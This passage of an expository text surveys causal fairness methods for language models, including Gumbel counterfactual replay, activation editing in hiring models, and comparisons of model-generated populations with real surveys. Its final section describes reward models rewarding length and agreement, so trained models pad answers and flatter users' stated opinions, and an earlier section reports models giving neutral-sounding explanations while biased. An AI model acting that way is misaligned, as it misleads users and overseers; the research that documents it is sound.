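Suppose the firm asks a language model whether to shortlist Nadia and gets a "no". It sends the same résumé under the name Daniel and gets a "yes". The name or the random draws may have made the difference. Running both prompts many times shows how much the name changes the probability of a "yes". This comparison is interventional, because it describes how the model responds to each text in general. Nadia might instead ask whether the run that rejected her would have accepted Daniel. That is a counterfactual about a single run, and answering it requires a way to apply that run's randomness to the other prompt.

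### Replaying a run with the same noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently proposed the same method. They write the choice of each token as an equation. The network gives every token t a probability p(t), the sampler draws a separate noise value g(t) for each one, and

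chosen token = the t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its probability p(t). (A computer can produce Gumbel noise as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.) All the chance is now in the noise, so the output is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, and the three-step counterfactual applies:

1. Find the noise behind the original output.
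2. Change the prompt, part of the output or the model itself.
3. Generate the text again from that point, with the same noise at each position.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator during the original run, so they can reproduce the noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues can start from a text without a record of its noise. At each position, they draw a plausible total (log probability plus noise) for the token that appears in the text, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the log probabilities to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so this method gives a distribution of alternative texts.

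Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, and "yes" wins. Noise values of 1.41 for "yes" and 1.12 for "no" would produce this result. With the same noise, two edited prompts give:

| Probability of "yes" | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (original) | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | −0.08 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.61 | No |

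An edit that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7 can never turn this "yes" into a "no", because it raises the total for "yes" and lowers the total for "no". An edit that lowers the probability to 0.4 sometimes does. Any noise that gives "yes" at 0.4 also gives "yes" at 0.6, so of every 60 runs that originally gave "yes", 40 still do. The answer therefore stays the same with probability 2/3, compared with 0.4 if the noise is redrawn.

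This property, called counterfactual stability, means that the original token can be replaced only by a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor or shrunk by a smaller one.

### What the replays found

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the same noise, it followed the original until the sighting of a magical island, then ended happily instead of sadly. Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so once one word changes, the later values are applied to different probabilities and the stories diverge.

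They also used the method to look for bias in lists of fictional people generated by two models. Each record had ten entries in a fixed order, with sex second, race fourth, and occupation, income and education last. They changed a person's sex or race and replayed the rest of the record. Among the 114 people that Llama invented, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women the same or a higher income if they had been men. This difference was not visible in the original lists, where the median income was identical for both sexes. In the 158 records from Ministral 8B, changing people's race from Asian American to Black shifted their occupations from science and technology towards the humanities.

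These are effects in a population the model invented, and they depend on the order of the list. Education comes after income, so it can't mediate any of the effect of sex on income. Race comes after sex, so changing a person's sex can change their race, though no sensible causal graph of real people has an arrow from sex to race. Race may therefore mediate part of the "total effect" of sex.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, to test whether edits meant to alter one behaviour also affect others. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Another shifted the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, so that biographies of men looked on average like biographies of women. The researchers generated 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences and replayed them in each edited model. The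 most precise edits, to single facts, still changed 10–15% of the text, and the gender edit also altered unrelated sentences. Edit distance may exaggerate these side effects, because a tiny shift in probability can change one early word and therefore the rest of the sentence. The Louvre edit was also incomplete. When the researchers replayed 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% of the replays mentioned Rome.

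### A choice that data cannot confirm

The 2/3 in the example depends on the sampler. Running the two prompts shows only that "yes" has a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other. As in the shortlist experiment, those rates don't show how the outcomes pair up. A "yes" could stay "yes" after the edit with any probability from 0 to 2/3, and the Gumbel-max sampler gives the largest.

A language model differs from a job applicant in one respect, which is that an engineer wrote the sampler and can read the code. But a different sampler with identical probabilities can give a different counterfactual. A common alternative lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the token on which a random number lands. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities as follows:

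| | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the vocabulary lists "yes" first, "yes" covers the same stretch of the line before and after, so a "yes" always stays "yes". If the vocabulary lists "no" first, "yes" moves from between 0.4 and 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.6, and a "yes" stays "yes" only half the time. It would be odd if an applicant's counterfactual depended on the order of a word list.

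Stability rules out some of these oddities, but not all. Ravfogel and colleagues give another argument for Gumbel noise. If each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen, then only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two options. They acknowledge that the premise, an old model of human choice, is "an appeal to precedent". Chatzi and colleagues also accept that stability must be justified in each application.

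Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that noise does not belong in the causal model. In a nondeterministic causal model, each variable has a probability distribution given its causes, and no hidden factor determines the outcome. The original run therefore gives no information about what a different prompt would have produced, and finding out what might have happened requires running the other prompt.

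Beckers argues that people intend language models to be understood this way. A computer generates its "random" numbers with a program, which may start from the time of day. If we take this implementation literally, the counterfactual answer could change because someone asked on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The Gumbel method avoids this problem by replacing the sampler with a more convenient one, but Beckers objects that it still treats the replacement as part of the model.

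Someone who wants stability can add it to Beckers's account as a rule that excludes certain tokens. The rule gives different numbers from Gumbel-max:

| Chance that the original "yes" survives | Falls to 0.4 | Rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fresh sampling | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fresh sampling with the stability rule | 0.4 | 1 |
| Anything the two rates allow | 0 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 1 |

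The added rule can produce the wrong average rate of "yes". If the edited prompt raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7, every original "yes" stays "yes", and 70% of the original "no" answers become "yes". Averaged over all runs, the counterfactual rate of "yes" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, but the edited prompt actually gives 70%. Gumbel-max and plain fresh sampling both average to 70%.

This dispute matters less for counterfactual fairness than for a complaint about a single decision. Kusner and colleagues' definition compares the distribution of a person's predictions under each value of the attribute, before anyone knows which prediction was drawn. Running the model repeatedly on two given texts is enough to make that comparison. But suppose the model shortlists Nadia's résumé 60% of the time under her own name and 70% under Daniel's, and it has rejected her. The chance that her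 résumé would have been shortlisted under Daniel's name is 25% under Gumbel-max and 70% on Beckers's account, and the two rates alone are consistent with any figure from 25% to 100%. An honest answer would report the two rates and state the assumption used to choose among these figures.

### Carrying over the meaning of an answer

Replaying noise can also preserve the number of the option an agent chose rather than the caution behind the choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In an alternative scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2, even though it was cautious with the bear.

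The abstract counterfactuals method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as cautious or brave. It infers the noise behind the meaning, determines which meaning that noise would produce in the new scene, and then favours actions with that meaning. A person can define the categories of meaning in advance, or another language model can propose them.

Pona and colleagues tried this on the gender edit of GPT-2 XL, using 250 biographies and treating the subject's profession as the meaning to carry over. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token noise and in 4% with abstract counterfactuals.

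The test counts a changed profession as a failure, so the lower figure isn't evidence that gender has little effect on profession in the model. That criterion is reasonable for someone who wants the same biography with the gender changed. But an auditor who wants to know whether the edited model writes about fewer surgeons should not choose a method because it preserves professions.

### Fewer runs for the same precision

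Shared noise has a more modest use that doesn't depend on any view about counterfactuals. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, run several models on the same question with the same noise, so that no model has better luck than another. The average difference between two models' scores R and R′ is the same as with separate noise, but

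variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × Cov(R, R′)

If the models tend to be right or wrong together under the same noise, the covariance is positive and fewer runs are enough. On three standard benchmarks, using shared noise led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

The study compares models, but the same algebra applies to one model given two prompts. If the model answers "yes" 60% of the time for one name and 70% for the other, the difference between the two answers has a variance of 0.45 with separate noise and 0.09 with shared Gumbel noise, so a firm would need a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The reduction should be smaller for long answers, because the two texts diverge.

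When a judge picks the better of two answers, the conclusion can depend on whether the answers were generated with shared or separate noise. Two identical copies of a model always tie if they share noise, but each wins some of the time if they don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, even the ranking can differ between the two methods, regardless of the number of samples. Auditors who asked a judge whether a man or a woman got the better reply would have to report whether the replies shared noise.

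### Tracing an effect through the network

The methods so far treat the network as a fixed function from text to probabilities. Causal mediation analysis asks which parts of the network carry an effect. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020, with gender bias as their test case. In the hiring example, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on Nadia's résumé and store the activations of one layer.
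2. Run it on the same résumé under Daniel's name.
3. Run it on Daniel's version again, but overwrite that layer with the activations stored from Nadia's.

The third run uses Daniel's name but sets the layer to the values it had in Nadia's run. This is the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), with the layer as the mediator M. If the run gives Nadia's score, the layer carries the whole effect of the name, and if it gives Daniel's, the layer carries none of it. Measuring this counterfactual takes only one more run for a network, unlike for a person.

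### Removing race and gender from a hiring model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used activations both to study a model and to repair it. Earlier audits had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias on simple hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions in every prompt and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

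Models that had looked fair, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models, then showed differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Where a bias appeared, it always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. General sensitivity to wording, which a paraphrase baseline measures, doesn't easily explain that consistency. The explanations the models wrote before deciding sounded neutral, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

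The repair, called affine concept editing, starts from DiscrimEval's invented scenarios. At each layer, it averages the activations for each group and takes the difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. This gives a direction u, scaled to length 1. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processes a résumé, the edit replaces each activation vector v with

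v + (b − v·u) u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction, and the edit always moves it to b. If the group averages were 2 and 4, every résumé's position would become 3. Setting the position to zero instead made some models stop giving valid answers.

After the edit, the differences in interview rates were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma 3.

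The most informative test used résumés with no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models again favoured one group. A university also signals prestige and region, as the researchers acknowledge, but the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these universities, and removing it greatly reduced the gap. This is better evidence that the models were responding to race than the prompt experiment alone. It isn't conclusive, because a direction that separates two groups of prompts may also encode other differences between them.

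### Steering a model for tables

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) connect this kind of edit to counterfactual fairness. They tested it on TabPFN, a network that uses the same basic architecture as language models but makes predictions from tables. They used COMPAS records and a dataset of children with suspected urinary infections, with race as the protected attribute.

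They made some counterfactual records by changing only the entry for race. For others, they asked Llama 3 8B what else in the record would have been different, to try to produce the equivalent of Nadia's nine years of experience. They checked the generated records against a causal graph learned from the data and discarded 32% of those for the children and 23% of those for the defendants. The graph is a rough model that assumes linear effects and no hidden confounders, so the remaining records may still be wrong about a particular person.

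The difference between a layer's activations on the original and counterfactual records was used as a steering vector and added to the activations during prediction. With four vectors tested on both datasets, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by between 0.02 and 0.15 in seven of the eight combinations and rose by 0.165 in the other. Vectors from the simple change of race gave the larger reductions but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for those from the generated records.

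The method may not have removed a representation of race. Switching off the chosen layer reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, so the layer seems to have carried little of it. Adding the same vector to every record also leaves the distance between any two records at that layer unchanged. For example, subtracting 5 from positions 2 and 4 gives −3 and −1, which are still 2 apart, whereas Karvonen and Marks's edit would move both to 3. Any reduction in the effect of race must therefore come from how later layers respond to the shifted values. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

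Anderson and colleagues also report that steering mainly reduced the direct effect of race, which they contrast with effects through correlated features. But in their formulas, a direct effect is one that bypasses the chosen layer, whereas in fairness analysis it is one that bypasses variables such as experience or prior convictions. An effect could be direct in one sense and indirect in the other, and no law or ethical standard specifies which layers of a network an effect may pass through.

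### Access, and what an internal cause shows about a person

An outside auditor can use only some of these methods on a closed commercial model:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh runs of both prompts | Sending prompts |
| Abstract counterfactuals for a changed prompt | Sending many prompts, plus a way to classify the answers |
| Shared or stored noise | Control of the sampler, or all token probabilities at each step |
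| Recovering noise from an existing text | All token probabilities at each step |
| Mediation analysis, editing and steering | The weights, so that the auditor can read and change activations |

Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure bias in GPT-4o but could not have repaired it. Its developer could.

A model needs to represent sex to write "she" in a letter about Nadia, so finding such a representation is not evidence of unfairness. If changing the representation changes a decision that sex should not affect, that is evidence of unfair treatment. But the experiment holds the rest of the résumé fixed, so even a perfect edit would remove only the four points that come directly from sex and leave the ten that come through experience.

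## Comparing a model's causal effects with those of a real population

A hiring model gets Nadia's seven years of experience from her résumé. A firm might also ask a language model to write résumés, for instance to test its software with invented applicants, and the language model would then generate the years of experience itself.

A model that writes about a whole person also generates the other relationships that table-based software takes from the real world, such as how education depends on race or how income depends on education. Any of these relationships can differ from the one in the real population.

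Large differences between a model's population and the real one are common. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), Plečko, Okanović and colleagues asked models about rates in ten American datasets, such as how many 16-year-olds have used marijuana. On questions that combined several characteristics, no model tested, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did clearly better than a rule that gives everyone the population average, though newer models may. Such errors matter because an effect calculated from wrong rates can be wrong even if the causal graph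 is right.

### Replacing one relationship at a time

Plečko's *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* measures how each of these relationships changes a disparity. It builds on the standard fairness model, with attribute A, confounders Z, mediators M and outcome Y. Three relationships generate the data: how A and Z occur together, how M depends on them, and how Y depends on all the rest. Each relationship gets a switch, s, with two positions: r for the real population and g for the generative model. The average outcome for any combination of switches is

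Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, z, m; s₁) × P(m | a₂, z; s₂) × P(z | a₃; s₃)

This is the formula that gave the direct, indirect and spurious effects, with a source added to each factor. It needs the same assumptions about hidden common causes.

Let D(s₃, s₂, s₁) be the direct effect for one combination of switches. The change in the direct effect between the population and the model is then

D(g, g, g) − D(r, r, r) = [D(r, r, g) − D(r, r, r)] + [D(r, g, g) − D(r, r, g)] + [D(g, g, g) − D(r, g, g)]

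The first bracket is the change from replacing the relationship for the outcome, the second is for the mediators, and the third is for the background. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three brackets always sum to the total change in the direct effect. Plečko's theorem splits the changes in the indirect and spurious effects in the same way. The resulting nine terms together account for the whole difference between the model's disparity and the real one. For an ordinary predictor, only the three terms for replacing the outcome relationship can differ from zero.

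Replacing the mediators can change a direct effect. In the earlier example, a firm hires people from group 1 ten points less often than people from group 0 with the same education, and 60% of group 0 are graduates. Suppose a language model treats graduates from both groups alike but recommends non-graduates 20 points less often if they are from group 1. Averaged over the real members of group 0, its direct effect is 0.4 × (−20) = −8 points. If the model also writes the applicants, and makes 90% of those in group 0 graduates, the direct effect is only 0.1 × (−20) = −2 points. The model treats non-graduates just as unequally as before, so the effect shrinks only because it writes fewer of them.

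### Turning stories into data

To estimate the terms, Plečko needs data in which some relationships are real and others come from the model. The procedure for one survey record is:

1. Take the known facts from the survey, such as a White woman aged 30–34.
2. Ask the model for a story of under 200 words that mentions these facts and fills in the unknown ones, such as education, income and marijuana use, from lists of allowed values.
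3. Have an annotator, the language model Llama 3.3 70B, read the story and pick the value of each unknown fact.
4. Add the result to a table, and estimate the effects once the table is complete.

The facts given in the prompt determine which of the population's causal relationships are replaced with the model's. A prompt that gives the person's real education and income, and leaves only marijuana use open, replaces only the outcome relationship. A prompt that gives only race, age and sex also replaces the mediators, education and income. A prompt that gives only the country, the year and the kind of people, such as adults, replaces everything.

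With only the outcome replaced, the direct effect is the same quantity that prompt pairs differing in the stated race would measure.

Plečko tested ten open-weight models on 8,192 records from each of three American surveys. The effects in the real data, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Comparison and outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic against White: marijuana use in the past month | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
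| Black or Hispanic against White: diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Women against men: income below $50,000 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The signs of the indirect and spurious effects are reversed here so that each row adds up to the observed gap. The spurious effect for diabetes is negative because the Black and Hispanic respondents were younger.

### Amplified, dampened and reversed effects

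Each model has 27 effects to compare with the real ones, one for each combination of three paths, three stages of replacement and three surveys. Plečko calls an effect amplified if it has the same sign as the real one but is larger, dampened if it has the same sign but is smaller, and reversed if the sign changes. Depending on the model, 15–44% of the effects were amplified, 30–59% dampened and 7–44% reversed. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, amplified 44% and reversed 11%. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about a smaller model from the same developer.

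These labels ignore the size of a change, so even a nearly perfect model would be labeled as slightly wrong on almost every effect, either amplifying or dampening it. Three of the nine real effects are too close to zero for their sign to be known, so a reversal of one of those is little evidence of an error by the model.

The diabetes results for Qwen 3.5 27B are more informative, because the changes are large:

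| Relationships from the model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 | 3.2 |
| Outcome | 0.2 | 3.2 | −1.8 | 1.6 |
| All | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −9.7 |

A prompt-pair audit that gave the model each person's education, income, weight and exercise would find almost no effect of race on diabetes. But when the same model also generates the people, diabetes is 9.7 percentage points less common among the Black and Hispanic people than among the White people, the opposite of the pattern in the real population.

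### Gemma and marijuana

Plečko's main example is Gemma 3 27B. In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults were 3.8 points less likely to use marijuana than White adults of the same age, sex, education and income. The direct effect changed sign along the way:

| Relationships from Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
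| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| All | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Plečko concludes that Gemma encodes a stereotype that minorities use more marijuana. The shift from −3.8 to +4.3 is good evidence that Gemma's stories differ from the population. The difference is 8.1 points, with a margin of about 3.4, so it is very unlikely to be chance even among the 270 effects in the study. The stereotype itself is less certain, because it appears at only one of the three stages, depending on what the user's prompt leaves open. When the prompt states a person's education and income, the direct effect is slightly negative and could be zero. When Gemma generates everyone, the interval runs from −9.3 to +7.3.

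Most of the shift, 6.1 points, comes from letting Gemma write education and income. One explanation, as in the hiring example, is that Gemma's racial gap is larger at some levels of education and income, and it writes more people at those levels. But the prompt also changed, because Gemma now had to write education, income and marijuana use in one story. The decomposition assumes that marijuana use still depends on the other facts in the same way as when the prompt supplied them, which may not be true of a language model. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) points out that generating several attributes in a single pass can distort their joint distribution, because each depends on the order in which they appear. An auditor could check the assumption by putting the education and income that Gemma wrote into new prompts as known facts and seeing whether the rate of marijuana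 use stays the same.

The share of a change that each relationship receives also depends on the order of replacement. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, warned that attribution by successive replacement is therefore "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The hiring example shows how. The firm's real direct effect is −10 points at every level of education, and the model's is −2:

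| Order | Credited to the outcome relationship | Credited to education |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | +2 | +6 |
| Education first | +8 | 0 |
| Average of both orders | +5 | +3 |

Budhathoki and colleagues recommend the average over all orders, known as the Shapley value. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) notes that this takes far more computation, since the number of combinations to estimate doubles with each added relationship. Plečko always replaces the outcome first because the other orders would combine people invented by the model with real outcome rates, which an analyst would have to estimate from the survey. The order affects how much of the total change of 8.1 points is attributed to education and income (6.1 points here), but not the total itself.

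### Asking for causes from effects

The prompts so far have specified causes, and the model has generated effects. Users can also specify an effect, such as an occupation, and let the model generate a cause, such as the person's sex. Plečko's framework doesn't explicitly cover such queries.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied occupational gender bias in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They gave the model an occupation and a level of education, asked it for a story, and used a classifier to identify the main character's gender. Compared with the version trained only to predict text, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferences, and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning.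 Women were overrepresented relative to American labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female than male words, a difference the researchers consider too small to explain the shift.

The right answer to such a query is a prediction rather than a causal effect, because an occupation doesn't cause a person's sex. The prediction depends on both how many men and women there are and how sex affects careers. Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 30% of the men and 15% of the women earn over $100,000. Then a third of the people who earn that much are women (0.15 / 0.45). A model that picked a woman for a third of these high earners would be accurate, and would also reproduce the pay gap in the profiles it wrote.

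### Drawing people from an adjusted population

A firm may want invented applicants without that gap. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, propose to change the population first and draw people from it afterwards:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the attributes that the user has supplied and those to generate.
2. The system fits a statistical model to survey records of the relevant population.
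3. It obtains a causal graph from a library or from another language model.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the system adjusts the records accordingly.
5. The system draws a set of attributes from the adjusted population and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes a story around them.

The user can keep some routes on grounds of business necessity by listing permitted variables, and any route that passes through at least one of them is kept. Permitting education for salary keeps sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary, but not sex → employment → salary. If sex also influences a cause of a permitted variable, that cause should be listed too. Otherwise the data may not identify the permitted effect, and the method assumes that people keep their rank, so that a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women would earn more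 than 70% of comparable men. This is the same untestable assumption as ρ = 1 in Silva's example.

The theorem covers the case with no permitted routes. Let a₀ be a reference group and let y stand for all the attributes that A may influence. After the adjustment,

P_adjusted(y | a, z) = P_real(y | a₀, z) for every group a

P_adjusted(a | z, y) = P_real(a | z)

Under the first equation, everyone of the same age gets the reference group's distribution of education, jobs and salaries. The second equation follows from the first by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 30% of both sexes at that age now earn over $100,000. Then half of the 40-year-olds who earn that much are also women, so knowing someone's salary no longer helps predict their sex.

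The reference groups in the experiments were men and White people. Using women as the reference group instead of men would satisfy the theorem equally well, but everyone would earn less. The guarantee holds only among people with the same z, so a difference in age between the sexes can still produce a gap unless the user also removes the spurious effect.

It covers only what the system generates. If a firm supplies Nadia's real seven years of experience and asks the system to generate the rest of her profile, part of the effect of sex is already in the input. Okanović and colleagues solve this by overwriting the supplied attributes that sex influences, which would turn her seven years into nine. That is harmless when the applicant is invented, but a firm can't change a real applicant's résumé.

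### Who chooses the attributes

Okanović and colleagues tested the system with four language models, the same three surveys and a synthetic population with known equations. Removing all effects lowered the average gap in the final outcomes from 6.6 to 0.5 points. For intermediate attributes, such as income in the marijuana survey, the average gap fell from 8.7 to 0.6 points. Across all settings, the effect chosen for removal shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and in the other seven it was already below 0.8 points. When the user permitted education in the synthetic population, the salary gap fell only from 9.3 to 4.2 points.

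The results were almost identical for all four models, from Qwen3 4B to Gemma 4 31B. This is expected, because a separate sampler draws the attributes and the language model only has to put them into words. An annotator reading the stories recovered 98.7–99.99% of the sampled values.

Language models can be poor at sampling, which is a good reason to draw the attributes outside the model. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports extreme skews in gender and race even when the prompt included the distribution to sample from. Okanović and colleagues found something similar when they tried to reproduce the real gaps without removing anything. Llama 3 8B missed the gap in final outcomes by an average of 4.1 points with a plain prompt, 12.4 points when the prompt contained the correct probabilities, and 0.6 points with the external sampler.

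The experiment therefore supports the claim that the whole system produces stories with the chosen attributes in the chosen proportions. It provides no evidence that any of the four models is fair. Without the sampler, the model's own relationships between attributes apply again, so the adjusted population would not protect a firm that used the model alone to score applicants.

Even within the system, the model determines every detail that the sampler doesn't set. In one published example, the sampler set a woman's age, education, part-time work and salary, and the model named her Martha and made her a library assistant who loves gardening. If it made every such woman a library assistant and every such man a site manager, the measured effects would still be zero. Gadhia and colleagues found that stories can differ in this way even when the prompt fixes gender, occupation and education. After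 each stage of training, stories about men were 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations more varied than the original model's. Stories about women became 0.3 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, with no significant gain after the later ones. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that removing the measured effects doesn't guarantee a story free of stereotypes.

### The graph, the survey and the annotator

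Both methods start from a causal graph that someone has to choose. Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could propose one from the names of the variables. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts, and the best open model matched it in 36. Astra's errors were reasonable. In the reference graph for the income survey, working hours influence the type of employer, but Astra always reversed the arrow. In the reference graph for a content moderation example, an author's language influences the content of a message, but Astra usually treated the content as a background factor. This would turn part of an indirect effect of language into a spurious one, so a user who removed only indirect effects would get a different result.

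The surveys also only approximate the population. The marijuana survey records what people report, so the figure of −3.8 points would be wrong if one group were less willing to admit to using marijuana. The diabetes survey records diagnoses, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as healthy. As with COMPAS, the "direct" effect may include effects that pass through unrecorded mediators. For example, the marijuana graph leaves out the state where a person lives, although drug laws differ between states.

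The annotator could bias the comparison despite its high overall accuracy. Plečko compared its answers with a person's on 140 facts from the stories. The person found 4.9% of them impossible to determine, and the two agreed on 96.4% of the rest. But 140 facts, spread over ten models and several variables, are too few to tell whether the errors depend on race. Plečko's annotator also had to choose an answer even when the story was unclear, whereas Okanović and colleagues let theirs answer that the information was not available. If 4.9% of the stories in each group were unclear about marijuana, and Plečko's annotator chose "yes" for Black and Hispanic characters and "no" for White ones, this would create a gap of 4.9 points, more than Gemma's 4.3. That is the worst case, but the annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, was itself one of the ten models being tested for racial bias. Deleting names and mentions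 of race before annotation would be a simple safeguard.

### Whether a model should match reality

Plečko's labels compare a model's effect with the real one, but a departure from the real effect can be good or bad. American men earn more than women in most occupations, by a median of $7,592 across the 25 for which van der Linden and colleagues had figures. Three of their four models gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries. Compared with the population, these models dampen a real effect to zero, but counterfactual fairness requires that there be no direct effect. Van der Linden and colleagues call the labour statistics a descriptive baseline "rather than a normative ideal".

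For diabetes, by contrast, accuracy protects the disadvantaged group. A health service that used Qwen's stories to plan clinics would expect too few Black and Hispanic patients, because the stories don't reproduce a real difference in risk.

Other audits use different reference points. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared the gender of characters in stories about 106 occupations with labour statistics and with a survey of what people believe about each occupation. Women made up over 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) deliberately uses an unrealistic population of 10,000 invented Indians, assigning attributes such as age, gender and caste almost independently so that rare combinations are common enough to study. The results show how a model treats each combination, but not how often real people would be affected.

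The choice of population matters as much as the choice of standard. All three of Plečko's surveys describe adults in the United States, but a general-purpose model has users everywhere. This wide range of users is part of the argument that no such model can be fair for every use. A firm that hires in one city would need records of its own applicants, and for Nadia's case those records would have to show how sex affects careers in that city.

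## Experiments in training models to ignore irrelevant attributes

A developer who finds that a model's answers depend on users' race can edit the model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, or change the training that produced the dependence. Much of that training uses a reward model, which scores responses so that the language model can learn to produce high-scoring ones.

### How irrelevant features earn reward

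The usual procedure has three steps:

1. People read a prompt x and two responses to it, and choose the better one.
2. The reward model r learns to predict their choices. It estimates the probability that people choose y₁ over y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
3. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

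The reward model learns any feature that predicts people's choices, whether or not it makes a response better. If people often choose longer answers because these tend to be more thorough, the reward model favors length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. If people like to be agreed with, the language model learns to endorse whatever opinion the user has stated, which is called sycophancy. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new data contains the same association.

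Reward models can also score a response higher because it states the writer's identity. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on advice from Reddit, using upvotes as the record of preference. They put a short statement about the adviser, such as "I am a woman", in front of a response. In a reward model for legal advice, a response with this statement scored higher than an identical response without it 98.8% of the time.

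That figure exaggerates the problem, because a tiny but consistent difference in score is enough to win every comparison between identical texts. Comparisons between different responses are more informative. The reward model normally agreed with the human choice 79% of the time, but adding "I am a woman" to the worse response lowered agreement by 18 percentage points. On questions about human resources, adding "I am a man" to the better response and "I am a woman" to the worse one reduced agreement to 47%, which is below chance.

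The preference seems to come mainly from the data. Before training, the base models differed in which groups they favoured. After training on Reddit advice, they consistently favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels. After training on machine-written responses, they favoured responses with no statement, and "white" often beat "black". Kumar and colleagues then added copies of each training example with random statements attached and left the human choice unchanged. This greatly reduced the effect on agreement and lowered accuracy only slightly. The study did not train a language model with these rewards, so it shows what they would encourage during training but not how the trained model would behave.

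### A definition for open-ended answers

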